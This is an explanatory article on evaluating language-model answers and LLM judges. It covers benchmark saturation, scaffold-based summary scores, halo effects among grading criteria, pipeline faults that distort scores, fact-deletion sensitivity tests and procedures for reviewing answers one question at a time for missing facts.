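Repeated runs don't show whether a different set of questions would have produced the same ranking. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) estimate this uncertainty from the number of questions. They divide the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error, *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ SE, and convert the result into a saturation index, exp(−*R*²). An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with its standard error. By this measure, 29 of 60 well-known benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

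That count depends on a debatable choice. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model gets 90 percent of 400 questions right and the fifth-best gets 80 percent. Using all 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points and the gap is four times as large, so the index is almost zero. Using the square root, 20, the standard error is 11 points and the index is 0.45, which the researchers call moderate saturation. When they used the full number of questions, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Someone testing a single question set should use the actual number of questions.

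Scores can also bunch together far below the maximum, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. If four chatbots each state about 40 percent of the required facts, they may share the same gaps, or the list may contain facts that no reasonable answer would include.

### Eight models summarise 445 contracts

Fahimi and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow encountered saturation while choosing a model to write summaries. They had GPT-4.1 grade summaries by eight models on faithfulness, completeness, understandability and freedom from hallucination. On 445 contracts, the models' average scores differed by 0.00225 for freedom from hallucination, 0.025 for understandability and 0.057 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Results were similar on three public collections with almost 16,000 documents, where every model averaged at least 9.97 out of 10 for freedom from hallucination.

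The flat hallucination score may be correct, because good models may rarely invent anything when they summarise a contract. But evaluators can't use it to choose between those models.

Completeness varied more, by 0.182. GPT-4o received 0.71 for completeness, although its summaries contained only 6 percent of the facts that GPT-4.1 had listed from the contracts. Each contract yielded some 60 to 100 facts, and a summary shouldn't contain all of them. Even the best model covered only 20 percent.

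The judge's completeness score could rank the eight models, since apart from ties it put them in the same order as the share of facts covered, with GPT-4o last on both. But GPT-4o's completeness score of 0.71 still looks too high, because a second set of scores shows that its summaries also left out most of the main facts.

#### The scaffold scores

The researchers' alternative, the Semantic Scaffold, is a list that GPT-4.1 extracts once from each source and then uses for every summary. It contains facts, questions that the document answers, and attributes of the people, organisations and things in it. GPT-4.1 labels facts and questions as main points or supporting details. Three scores follow from the list:

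- Fact Preservation Score (FPS) = (main facts kept ÷ main facts listed) × (1 − supporting facts kept ÷ supporting facts listed)
- Question Preservation Score (QPS) = (main questions answered ÷ main questions listed) × (1 − supporting questions answered ÷ supporting questions listed)
- Entity Preservation Score (EPS) = attributes kept ÷ attributes listed

The second factor in FPS is never more than 1, so the share of main facts a model keeps is at least as high as its FPS. GPT-4o's FPS on the contracts was 0.16. It probably kept little more than 16 percent of the main facts, since it included so few facts of any kind. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.50, so it kept at least half.

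The second factor also causes a serious flaw, because it reduces the FPS to zero for any summary that states every supporting fact, even one that also states every main fact. The researchers illustrate the formula with a page of Windows camera settings that has four main facts and three supporting ones. The first two rows of the table are their examples, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Summary | Main facts kept | Supporting facts kept | FPS |
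|---|---|---|---|
| By a small ServiceNow model | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| By GPT-4o | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |
| With one main fact and nothing else | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.25 |
| With every fact | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

One of the supporting facts is that some desktop programs may still use the camera after the user has switched off access for apps. This matters to someone who changes the setting so that nobody can watch them, yet including it lowers a summary's FPS. Fahimi and colleagues warn against using FPS alone where supporting details matter, as in clinical trial protocols or audits, and mention reporting the coverage of main and supporting facts separately. An evaluator looking for omissions should report them separately and drop the penalty for including supporting facts.

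#### What a wider spread proves

On the contracts, the three scaffold scores varied by 0.32 to 0.48 between models, much more than the judge's scores. Fahimi and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but with 445 contracts and a scale from 0 to 1, the standard error of a difference is at most about 0.03, so the choice of contracts can't explain gaps this large.

Even when scores vary widely, the highest-scoring summaries aren't necessarily the best. The researchers also tested 235 screenshots of software problems that people had summarized. The human summaries had the lowest QPS of the nine sets and the second-lowest FPS. Either people are worse at this task than almost every model tested, or the two scores reward something other than what people try to write. The researchers haven't yet compared the scores with readers' preferences.

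GPT-4.1 also extracted the facts, judged the summaries and wrote one of the eight sets. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini ranked first on both QPS and EPS for the contracts. The result may be fair, but a judge from another company would make it more convincing.

*RECOM* (2026) tested metrics on five open models' answers to questions from Reddit. It measured separately how well each metric distinguished real answers from randomly mismatched ones and how well it distinguished the models from one another. No metric did both well. An evaluator who replaces a saturated score with one that varies more has therefore solved only the problem of distinguishing the models.

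### Merged criteria

Many judges grade accuracy, completeness and clarity separately. If the three scores always rise and fall together, they contain little more information than one score, and a low score for completeness may not mean that anything is missing. When a human grader's general impression influences every separate grade, psychologists call it the halo effect.

Feuer and colleagues looked for it in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. Four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, where 1 means an identical order.

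This doesn't prove that the judges confused the criteria, because a better model may write answers that are both more correct and more complete. The overall verdicts are stronger evidence of a problem. If a judge followed its instructions, its five grades should largely explain its verdict, but they left 26 percent of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and as much as 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Conciseness was the most distinct criterion, but it had little effect on the judges' verdicts.

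This was not visible in the published ranking. Arena-Hard Auto converts verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. After that conversion, the five criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variation, so the ranking looked far more orderly than the judgements behind it. An evaluator should therefore look for merged criteria in the original grades.

Feuer and colleagues also used a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently each criterion behaved across questions. Alpha was at least about 0.90 for completeness, correctness and style. But *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that clustered errors can raise alpha, so a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. To find where a judge goes wrong, the paper recommends counting how often it wrongly passes and how often it wrongly fails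 each checklist item.

#### Whether people do the same

Human graders might merge criteria just as much. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Simple correlations between the grades would have been misleading, because good writers tend to do well on every criterion, so Sunkavalli used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each grader's strictness, then measured the remaining correlation.

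When the models and trained human graders scored the same English essays on the same criteria, the models showed less halo than the people. The planned comparison had shown the opposite, with an average of 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for the people, but the models had graded Portuguese essays on one set of criteria and the people had graded English essays on another.

| Essay set | Models, median | Two human graders |
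|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, at least one of the two people showed more halo than any of the models, so replacing a model judge with a person won't necessarily separate the criteria. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence of excess halo in the models, but considers the question unresolved because he ran the second comparison after seeing the first result. The measure is also unstable. The same people's scores ranged from 0 to 0.26 when he analysed them alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when he analysed them together with the models.

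Asking about one criterion at a time seems to help. When Sunkavalli did this with six cheaper models, halo fell for five of them, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate questions as its main method for the same reason. When Feuer and colleagues graded the criteria separately, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models didn't, so separate questions may improve the diagnosis of an answer without changing which model comes first.

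### A sudden fall

The hallucination scores were nearly perfect for single documents but dropped sharply in another of Fahimi and colleagues' tests, in which five models summarised groups of related documents in no more than 100 words. On two collections, one of financial reports and one of government documents, the models' average score fell from about 10 to about 5 out of 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 10.00 to 3.63 on the financial reports.

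The researchers read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and found that the judge had often treated omitted detail as unsupported. It had compared each short summary with a reference text of 450 to 600 words. Invention wasn't the main cause of the low scores, although someone who saw only the number would conclude that the models had started inventing things. In one example, a summary said that a permit programme "was amended", but the judge required the number of the law, the year and the agreement it had changed.

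Unlike a judge that misses omissions, this one reacted to the missing detail but marked it as the wrong kind of error. A developer who trusted the score might try to stop the model from inventing facts, when the problem was choosing which facts to fit into 100 words.

The explanation is convincing for the three publicly available models, whose summaries represented 96 to 99 percent of facts faithfully on a separate measure. For ServiceNow's two internal models, that share was only 73 and 81 percent, so some of their low scores may be deserved. The researchers also removed the word limit. If the limit alone had caused the fall, scores should have recovered, but the best overall score dropped further, from 6.7 to 5.8 on the government documents. The new prompt also asked for a different kind of summary, so this test can't show whether the limit alone caused the fall.

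Other sudden falls reflect a real loss of content. Human graders confirmed such a loss in Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' style-restricted answers. The graders' scores for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as those for verbosity and readability, so they weren't just reacting to shorter or plainer text.

#### Splitting the fall by question type

Suppose a chatbot's average completeness drops from 0.80 to 0.70 on 100 questions. If the 80 simple questions still average 0.80 but the 20 multi-part questions have fallen from 0.80 to 0.30, the search is worth checking, because it may be finding passages for only one part of each question.

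The same drop can occur without any change to the chatbot if the second set has a larger share of hard questions. If easy questions average 0.90 and hard ones 0.50, a set with 75% easy questions averages 0.80, and a set with 50% averages 0.70. The evaluator should therefore confirm that both averages come from the same questions.

#### Splitting it by stage

The next step is to find where the change occurred, and the judge is the easiest stage to check. The evaluator keeps some old answers and has the current judge grade them again. If their scores have fallen too, the judge or its prompt has changed. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models as judges, and switching to the newer model shifted the essay scores in every pair. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading 20 fixed essays would usually have revealed four of the five shifts,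 but the smallest, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

The software around the judge can also fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose scoring instructions had accidentally disappeared. The program couldn't read the judge's replies, so it gave every criterion a score of 3 without reporting an error. These scores were slightly closer to the human scores than the working judge's were, so the system selected the broken version as the best. In another case, the scoring script gave correct answers zero because they arrived as a list and it expected a different format. An evaluator can catch both faults by reading a few of the judge's raw replies and counting how many the program failed to interpret.

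The answers may have been damaged before the judge saw them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* reports that one judge's accuracy fell by 32 points in Turkish but not in English. The researchers had given the models that wrote the test items a length limit meant for the judges' one-word verdicts, which cut off many of the Turkish texts. The drop persisted when they went from 50 items to 500, so the extra data made the result look more reliable without revealing the mistake.

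In a retrieval system, a combination of scores can point to the faulty stage. According to *AutoRAG evaluation metrics*, a guide from the software company Red Hat, high faithfulness with low answer correctness means that the retrieved text lacks the most accurate answer, though the model may also have ignored a retrieved fact.

### Deleting known facts

The decisive test for any of these problems is to damage good answers in a known way and see which scores change. *Litmus* (2026) uses the term "degradation sensitivity" for how much a metric's score drops as the damage becomes more severe.

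In 2025, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues at EURECOM, a French research institute, used the idea to compare metrics. For *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), they took 100 questions with reference answers and had a program write five versions of each answer. The first version only rephrased the original, and each of the other four altered more facts than the one before. In an answer about American independence, for example, 4 July 1776 became 5 August 1776, then 5 August 1781, and finally British rule became Spanish rule.

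A good metric's scores should fall as damage to the answer increases, so their correlation with the damage should be close to −1. RAGAS, a tool that splits the answer and the reference into single claims and compares them, reached −0.87. Six model judges that scored answers directly reached only −0.62 to −0.74. RAGAS's average score fell from 1 to about 0.2, roughly the share of facts still intact in the worst version.

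One judge, Prometheus, had fairly flat average scores, yet its correlation of −0.62 was close to that of some other judges. A small but regular drop can produce a respectable correlation, so the evaluator should also look at how far the score falls.

The study altered facts but didn't delete any, so its ranking of metrics may not hold for omissions, which are harder for model judges to detect.

#### Ruling out other explanations

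A metric that only counted words would pass a deletion test, because every deletion makes an answer shorter. The evaluator therefore also needs other edited versions of the answer for comparison. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality being judged, and to change it when a small edit alters that quality. Karkehabadi and colleagues ran similar checks on their own method, which edits the source instead of the summary. Deleting the relevant fact from the source separated complete from incomplete summaries reasonably well (0.73 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance), while deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to chance.

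For chatbot answers, the test has four steps.

1. Take some answers that contain every fact on their required-fact lists.
2. Make one copy of each with a critical fact deleted, and check that the fact doesn't remain elsewhere, as it sometimes did in Fox and colleagues' notes.
3. Make two more copies, one reworded with nothing missing and one with a trivial sentence of similar length deleted.
4. Grade all the versions separately, in random order, without telling the judge which is which.

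The completeness score should fall only when the critical fact is missing, and the accuracy and clarity scores should then stay about the same. If they fall too, the judge is not scoring the criteria separately. If the hallucination score falls, the judge is counting the missing fact as an invented one, as it did with the 100-word summaries.

#### A flat metric that proves blind

In an invented example, a pharmacy compares four chatbots on 20 questions about medicines. A model judge gives them average completeness scores of 9.0, 9.1, 9.1 and 9.2 out of 10. When the judge grades the same answers again, each chatbot's average varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the smallest meaningful gap between two chatbots is 1.96 × 0.1 × √2, or about 0.28. The highest and lowest averages differ by only 0.2, so the scores don't show that any chatbot's answers are more complete than another's.

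The evaluator then writes 20 complete answers, each with five required facts, and has the judge grade several versions.

| Version of the 20 answers | Judge's completeness score | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Reworded, nothing missing | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| One trivial sentence deleted | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| One critical fact deleted | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Three required facts deleted, including the critical one | 9.0 | 0.4 |

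Removing the critical fact changed the judge's score no more than rewording the answer did. Removing three of the five facts lowered the score by only 0.2, which is within the noise. The score is effectively insensitive to these omissions, so similar scores for the four chatbots are no evidence that their answers are equally complete. If the chatbots' factual recall turns out to be 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.85, there was probably a real difference that the judge's scores didn't show.

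If deleting the critical fact had lowered the score to 7.5 while the reworded answers stayed at 9.1, that result would have shown that the judge can detect such gaps. The four similar scores would then suggest that the chatbots really are about equally complete, at least for the kinds of facts the evaluator deleted. *Litmus* treats sensitivity and validity as complementary because a metric can respond to deliberate damage and still fail to track the quality of real answers.

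## Reviewing answers one question at a time

Suppose a chatbot answers 40 questions, stating every required fact in 36 answers and none in the other 4. Its average recall is 36 ÷ 40, or 0.90, but that figure doesn't show whether the failures have anything in common. An evaluator who reads the four failed answers may find that they all concern doses for children, which suggests that the chatbot's search can't find a particular leaflet.

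Averages also don't show whether two chatbots fail on the same questions. *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) compares 17 models using the number of questions that both models get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If two chatbots fail the same four questions, the ratio is 4 ÷ 4, or 1, and the evaluator should check whether those questions or their required-fact lists are faulty. If each fails four questions but they share only two, the ratio is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33, and each chatbot could supply answers to two questions that the other gets wrong.

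A quick read often isn't enough to find such failures. Wenable Labs' *How We Think About RAG Evaluation (After Getting It Wrong Several Times)* (2026), a company's account of its own mistakes, describes a chatbot for questions about American transport regulations. The team approved it after skimming a handful of answers. But the search was returning state rules for questions about federal ones, and a compliance officer didn't notice until three weeks after launch. For a later chatbot on pharmaceutical quality, the company relied on automatic scores, which were above 0.9 for faithfulness. Specialists then judged nearly a third of the answers misleading because they lacked critical context. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't say how many answers the specialists read.

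### The procedure

A more careful review has seven steps.

1. Split the question into its parts, including any that the asker implies without stating.
2. Write down what the answer must contain before reading it.
3. Read the whole answer and mark each part as answered, partly answered or absent.
4. For each gap, note the missing fact and what could happen to a reader who doesn't know it.
5. Only then look at the automatic score.
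6. After the last answer, sort the gaps into types and count them.
7. Send unclear cases to a specialist.

The stated parts of the paracetamol question are how much the person can take and how often. The question also has parts the person didn't think to ask about. They have a cold, so they may be taking something else for it. The usual dose doesn't suit every adult, and anyone can take too much by accident. The table matches these parts to the five facts on the required-fact list and marks the two-statement answer against them.

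| Part of the question | Required fact | Mark | Possible consequence of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much in a day? | No more than 4 g in 24 hours | Answered | |
| How often? | At least four hours between doses | Answered | |
| Does the cold matter? | Many cold remedies contain paracetamol | Absent | The person also takes a hot lemon drink and exceeds 4 g |
| Is it safe for this adult? | Some people should ask a pharmacist or doctor first | Absent | Someone with a liver condition takes the full dose without asking |
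| What if I take too much? | Get medical advice urgently, even if you feel well | Absent | The person waits for symptoms while liver damage develops |

If the answer had added "ask a doctor first if you have liver disease", the fourth part would be only partly answered, because a heavy drinker still wouldn't know to ask. A "partly answered" mark is useful because the small models in Roy's tests more often covered critical facts insufficiently than left them out.

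The last column also tests the list. If the reviewer can't think of any consequence, the fact may not be material.

Suppose a model judge gave this answer 9 out of 10 for completeness. The score stays hidden until the reviewer's marks are final, because seeing it first might make the reviewer read less critically. The reviewer then records the disagreement with the judge, since a collection of such cases shows what the judge tends to miss.

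The reviewer then counts the gaps of each type. Suppose the 40 answers have 20 gaps between them. Nine are about other products, six are about people who need different advice, three are about what to do when something goes wrong, and two are parts of questions that the chatbot ignored. Since nearly half the gaps are about other products, the pharmacy could start by checking whether its search finds the passages on them. The reviewer should also count the answers that have at least one gap, since the paracetamol answer alone accounts for three of the 20.

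The unclear case is the NHS advice not to take paracetamol for more than three days, which isn't on the list. The reviewer can ask a pharmacist whether knowing this would change what a person with a cold does. That is easier to answer than whether the chatbot's reply is good, and the reviewer can reuse the pharmacist's answer for similar questions.

### Why the list comes before the reading

Not everyone agrees with the order of the second and third steps. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading some examples, because reviewers can concentrate so hard on its items that they overlook other problems, and because their idea of a good answer changes as they read.

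*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which Shankar co-wrote, calls this change criteria drift. Nine practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, which is a good reason to read some answers early. They also reinterpreted their existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two had required every item on the model's list to be a proper noun, but after seeing many lists that broke this rule, they were willing to accept lists in which most items were proper nouns.

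The second kind of drift is dangerous when a reviewer is looking for omissions. If 30 answers in a row leave out the warning about cold remedies, the reviewer may start to think the warning is optional.

Some evidence also suggests that criteria written after reading the answers depend too much on them. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, had five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people write criteria for three tasks, first from the task alone and then after seeing three model answers. At first, the experts drew on their training. One dietitian, for example, set limits for sugar, fibre and protein for a question about breakfast cereal. After reading the answers, all the groups based criteria on features already in them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the experts had already written down much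 of what they knew and so turned to something else in the second round.

An evaluator can read about 20 practice answers without a list, then use an independent source to list the material facts an answer should include, and finalize that list before the real review. The review form needs a space for problems the list doesn't cover. If one of those problems is that an answer omits a material fact, the reviewer adds the fact to the list and rereads the earlier answers.

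### Which answers to read

Reviewers should start with a random sample, because it is the only simple way to estimate how often answers have gaps. The sample should include answers that passed every automatic check. In *KLEAR* (2026), 301 Korean test questions had met all of a model judge's criteria, but people found at least one defect in 49 of them, or 16.3 percent. These were questions rather than answers, and the most common defect was poor readability. Still, a reviewer who read only the items the judge had flagged would have missed all 49.

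The reviewer then adds answers that are more likely to have gaps, or where a gap would do more harm.

- **Metrics disagree.** One example is an answer with a high completeness score from a judge but low recall on the required-fact list.
- **Repeated answers differ.** If the warning appears in three of five answers to the same question, the model can supply it but doesn't do so reliably. A fact missing from all five won't show up this way.
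- **The stakes are high.** A missing warning about an overdose matters more than a missing brand name.

Long answers also deserve extra attention. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), the three best judges disagreed with a person's labels on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The labels were about hallucinations, so disagreement about omissions could follow a different pattern.

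A judge's own confidence may help select answers, but the evidence is very limited. In *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026), the judge matched the majority of human graders on 5 of 6 cases where its confidence was high and on 4 of 8 where it was low. The graders had no majority verdict on another four low-confidence cases, so some of these may have been hard to judge.

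User complaints are a poor guide to omissions. *AI Evals* warns that feedback misses problems users don't report, and a user who never learned about cold remedies can't report that an answer left them out.

The reviewer has to keep the targeted answers out of the estimated rate. If 10 of 20 suspicious answers have gaps, that doesn't mean half of all answers do. The reviewer should also fix the rule for choosing targeted answers in advance. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) used two people and a program to label 98 model outputs. It set a rule beforehand to review every case where the three didn't all agree, because its first result, from a narrower selection, had been too high.

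### What a clean sample proves

If a reviewer reads 50 random answers and finds no gaps, about 6 percent of all answers could still have one. When a share *p* of all answers have a gap, the chance of seeing none in *n* random answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 50 answers, that chance is 5 percent when *p* is 5.8 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence, the reviewer can rule out only rates above 5.8 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three estimates this limit as 3 ÷ *n*.

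This assumes that the reviewer sees every gap. A reviewer who notices only half of them can rule out only rates twice as high.

| Random answers read, no gap found | Highest likely rate if the reviewer sees every gap | If the reviewer sees half | If the reviewer sees a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 28% | 56% |
| 50 | 6% | 12% | 23% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The figures in the last column aren't especially pessimistic, since the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. If a reviewer can't see a certain kind of gap at all, finding none in even 300 answers is no evidence of how often it occurs.

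If a reviewer finds gaps in 5 of 50 answers, the best estimate of the share with gaps is 10 percent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent.

### A false result that only reading exposed

Reading individual answers can also reveal that the test itself is broken. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, a July 2026 paper by Serkan Ballı, explains the 32-point fall in one judge's accuracy. The judge, a model called GLM, had to choose between a true statement about a text and a false one written by a model. GLM was right 96 percent of the time in English and about 64 percent in Turkish.

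The gap persisted when the test grew from 50 items to 500, so Ballı looked for a cause. A plausible one was GLM's training data, which seemed to contain relatively little Turkish. An experiment then appeared to narrow the cause down further. GLM was right 61 percent of the time when DeepSeek had written the false statements, and always right when Gemini had written them. DeepSeek's false statements averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. That difference was a clue, but Ballı took it as support for a new theory, that very short texts are hardest for the weakest judge.

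Then Ballı read about twenty of DeepSeek's items. None contained a usable false statement. In an audit, 81 percent of the items began with a cut-off pleasantry such as the Turkish for "Of course", 12 percent repeated the true statement word for word, and the rest were other fragments. The program had limited DeepSeek to five tokens, a limit meant for the judges and too short for a sentence. With a higher limit, 98.8 percent of the items were valid, and GLM chose correctly on all 80 items in the new test.

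The larger sample and the second experiment made the false result more convincing because neither involved looking at the text. Ballı now recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating anything, and reporting their average length. If 30 percent of items are bad, reading 13 gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one bad item, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. If only 10 percent are bad, it takes 44.

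This is one fault in one set of test items, and Ballı hadn't reread the English items to the same standard. But cut-off text is common in other evaluations. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, 258 of 900 answers stopped at the length limit. A cut-off answer is a special case for an evaluator looking for omissions, because the missing fact may have been in the next sentence and the remedy is a higher length limit.

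Correctness scores may not show that an answer was cut off. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested judges on a dental hygiene chatbot, and one judge gave cut-off answers an average of 0.936 for correctness and the other answers 0.935. Those scores could be fair, since half an answer can be entirely true, but they don't help identify the cut-off answers. A program can do better by flagging every answer that reaches the length limit.

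The judge's replies need the same attention. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tested whether signs of doubt, such as "unconfirmed rumor", survive when a system condenses its stored notes. When the judge found a clear sign of doubt, it sometimes added a remark that the software couldn't read, and the software recorded a failure. This fault raised the measured advantage of one way of writing the notes from 4.0 points to 9.3. The researchers found the cause by reading the judge's replies, and they now save every reply. Without the raw text, such a fault can remain unexplained. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, software couldn't interpret the judge's output for 30 of 210 responses, and the published data don't show whether the judge had refused, used the wrong format or run out of space.

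### Error analysis in current practice

Software teams call this kind of reading error analysis, and *AI Evals* treats it as the most important part of evaluation. The reviewer reads the full record of each conversation, including the documents that the system retrieved, and writes free-form notes about anything that went wrong, without needing to identify the causes yet. The reviewer then groups similar notes and counts how many are in each group.

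Husain and Shankar suggest collecting about 100 varied conversations and reading at least the first 30 without a model's help. A model can then search the rest for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. They advise against using the model earlier because its suggestions could bias the reviewer. The reviewer stops reading when new conversations no longer reveal new types of failure or change the existing ones.

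Reviewing answers one question at a time is a sensible way to find common failures, but it can miss rare ones. A gap that affects 2 percent of answers has a 55 percent chance of not appearing in 30 random answers, and a 13 percent chance of not appearing in 100.

Husain and Shankar's guide recommends that beginners note only the first failure in a conversation, because one error often causes the next. A reviewer looking for missing warnings should note them all, because one omission doesn't usually cause another. The guide also recommends that an expert in the subject do the reading, and an outsider with a good list can only partly replace that expert. Husain and Shankar describe their advice as strong opinions about what usually works, and they don't report experiments comparing it with other methods.

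### What the reading costs

Estimates of how long a review takes vary widely. For a minimal check, *AI Evals* suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs, or roughly 40 to 90 seconds each. That is enough time to notice an answer that stops in mid-sentence, but leaves little time to compare an answer with five required facts. In the 2026 study by Szymanski and colleagues, people spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for each task and 15 minutes reviewing its three answers. At that pace, 40 questions with one answer each would take ten hours, including nearly seven to write the criteria. Reviewing a second chatbot's answers against the same criteria would take a little over three hours. These estimates don't include researching the facts in official sources, which could easily take longer than reading the answers.

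Large reviews are possible. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), researchers read all 900 records of models carrying out tasks, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long. They read one model's records at a time and identified the types of failure as they went. What a reader notices in the first model's records affects what they look for in the next, so the researchers went back to check the earlier records for patterns they had found later. A reviewer comparing chatbots can avoid much of this problem by shuffling the answers, which also prevents one chatbot's answers from all being read at the end, when the reviewer is tired.

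Repairs also take time. In *KLEAR*, people successfully revised 35 of the 49 defective questions and discarded the other 14. Eight of the discarded questions failed a criterion they had met before revision. Someone who adds a missing warning to an answer therefore has to reread the whole answer.

### Tired, inconsistent and uninformed readers

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, some participants stopped after grading ten short outputs, while others continued for up to ten minutes. Three found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind at once and wanted the software to present one at a time. A form with one line per required fact lets reviewers work this way. Reviewers can check whether their standards have changed by regrading a few early answers at the end of the session without looking at their first marks.

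A second reviewer can catch lapses if both reviewers see the same text. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, two people agreed on 61 of the 62 outputs they saw in identical form. They disagreed on 11 of the other 35, which were long outputs that the software had shown differently to each person. Cut-off answers make agreement difficult even when everyone sees the same text. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four graders had an average kappa of 0.63 on complete answers but only 0.14 on cut-off ones.

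Two outsiders can agree and still miss the same fact. Practice doesn't necessarily help. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes people who graded chatbot answers over several rounds. After two rounds, they knew the criteria better but weren't necessarily more accurate. They tended to trust answers with more references without checking whether the references were real or relevant, and they often mixed up the criteria.

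Outsiders notice some real problems. Husain has found chatbots in specialized fields that failed to ask a follow-up question when a request was obviously vague, or lost track when someone sent several short messages. The lay people in the 2026 study by Szymanski and colleagues also noticed gaps, but mostly in what they themselves wanted to know. For a question about diet and Crohn's disease, one wanted the answer to explain what the disease is, while a dietitian wanted it to say how much fluid the person should drink, with a formula based on body weight. A lay reviewer could confidently approve an answer without that advice.

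The specialist should check the unclear cases and a random selection of the answers marked complete, without knowing how the reviewer marked them. The reviewer marks a case unclear only if they already suspect something, so the gaps they can't see are in the answers marked complete. If 3 out of 20 of those turn out to lack a material fact, the reviewer's list needs more work, and so do the answers already approved with it.
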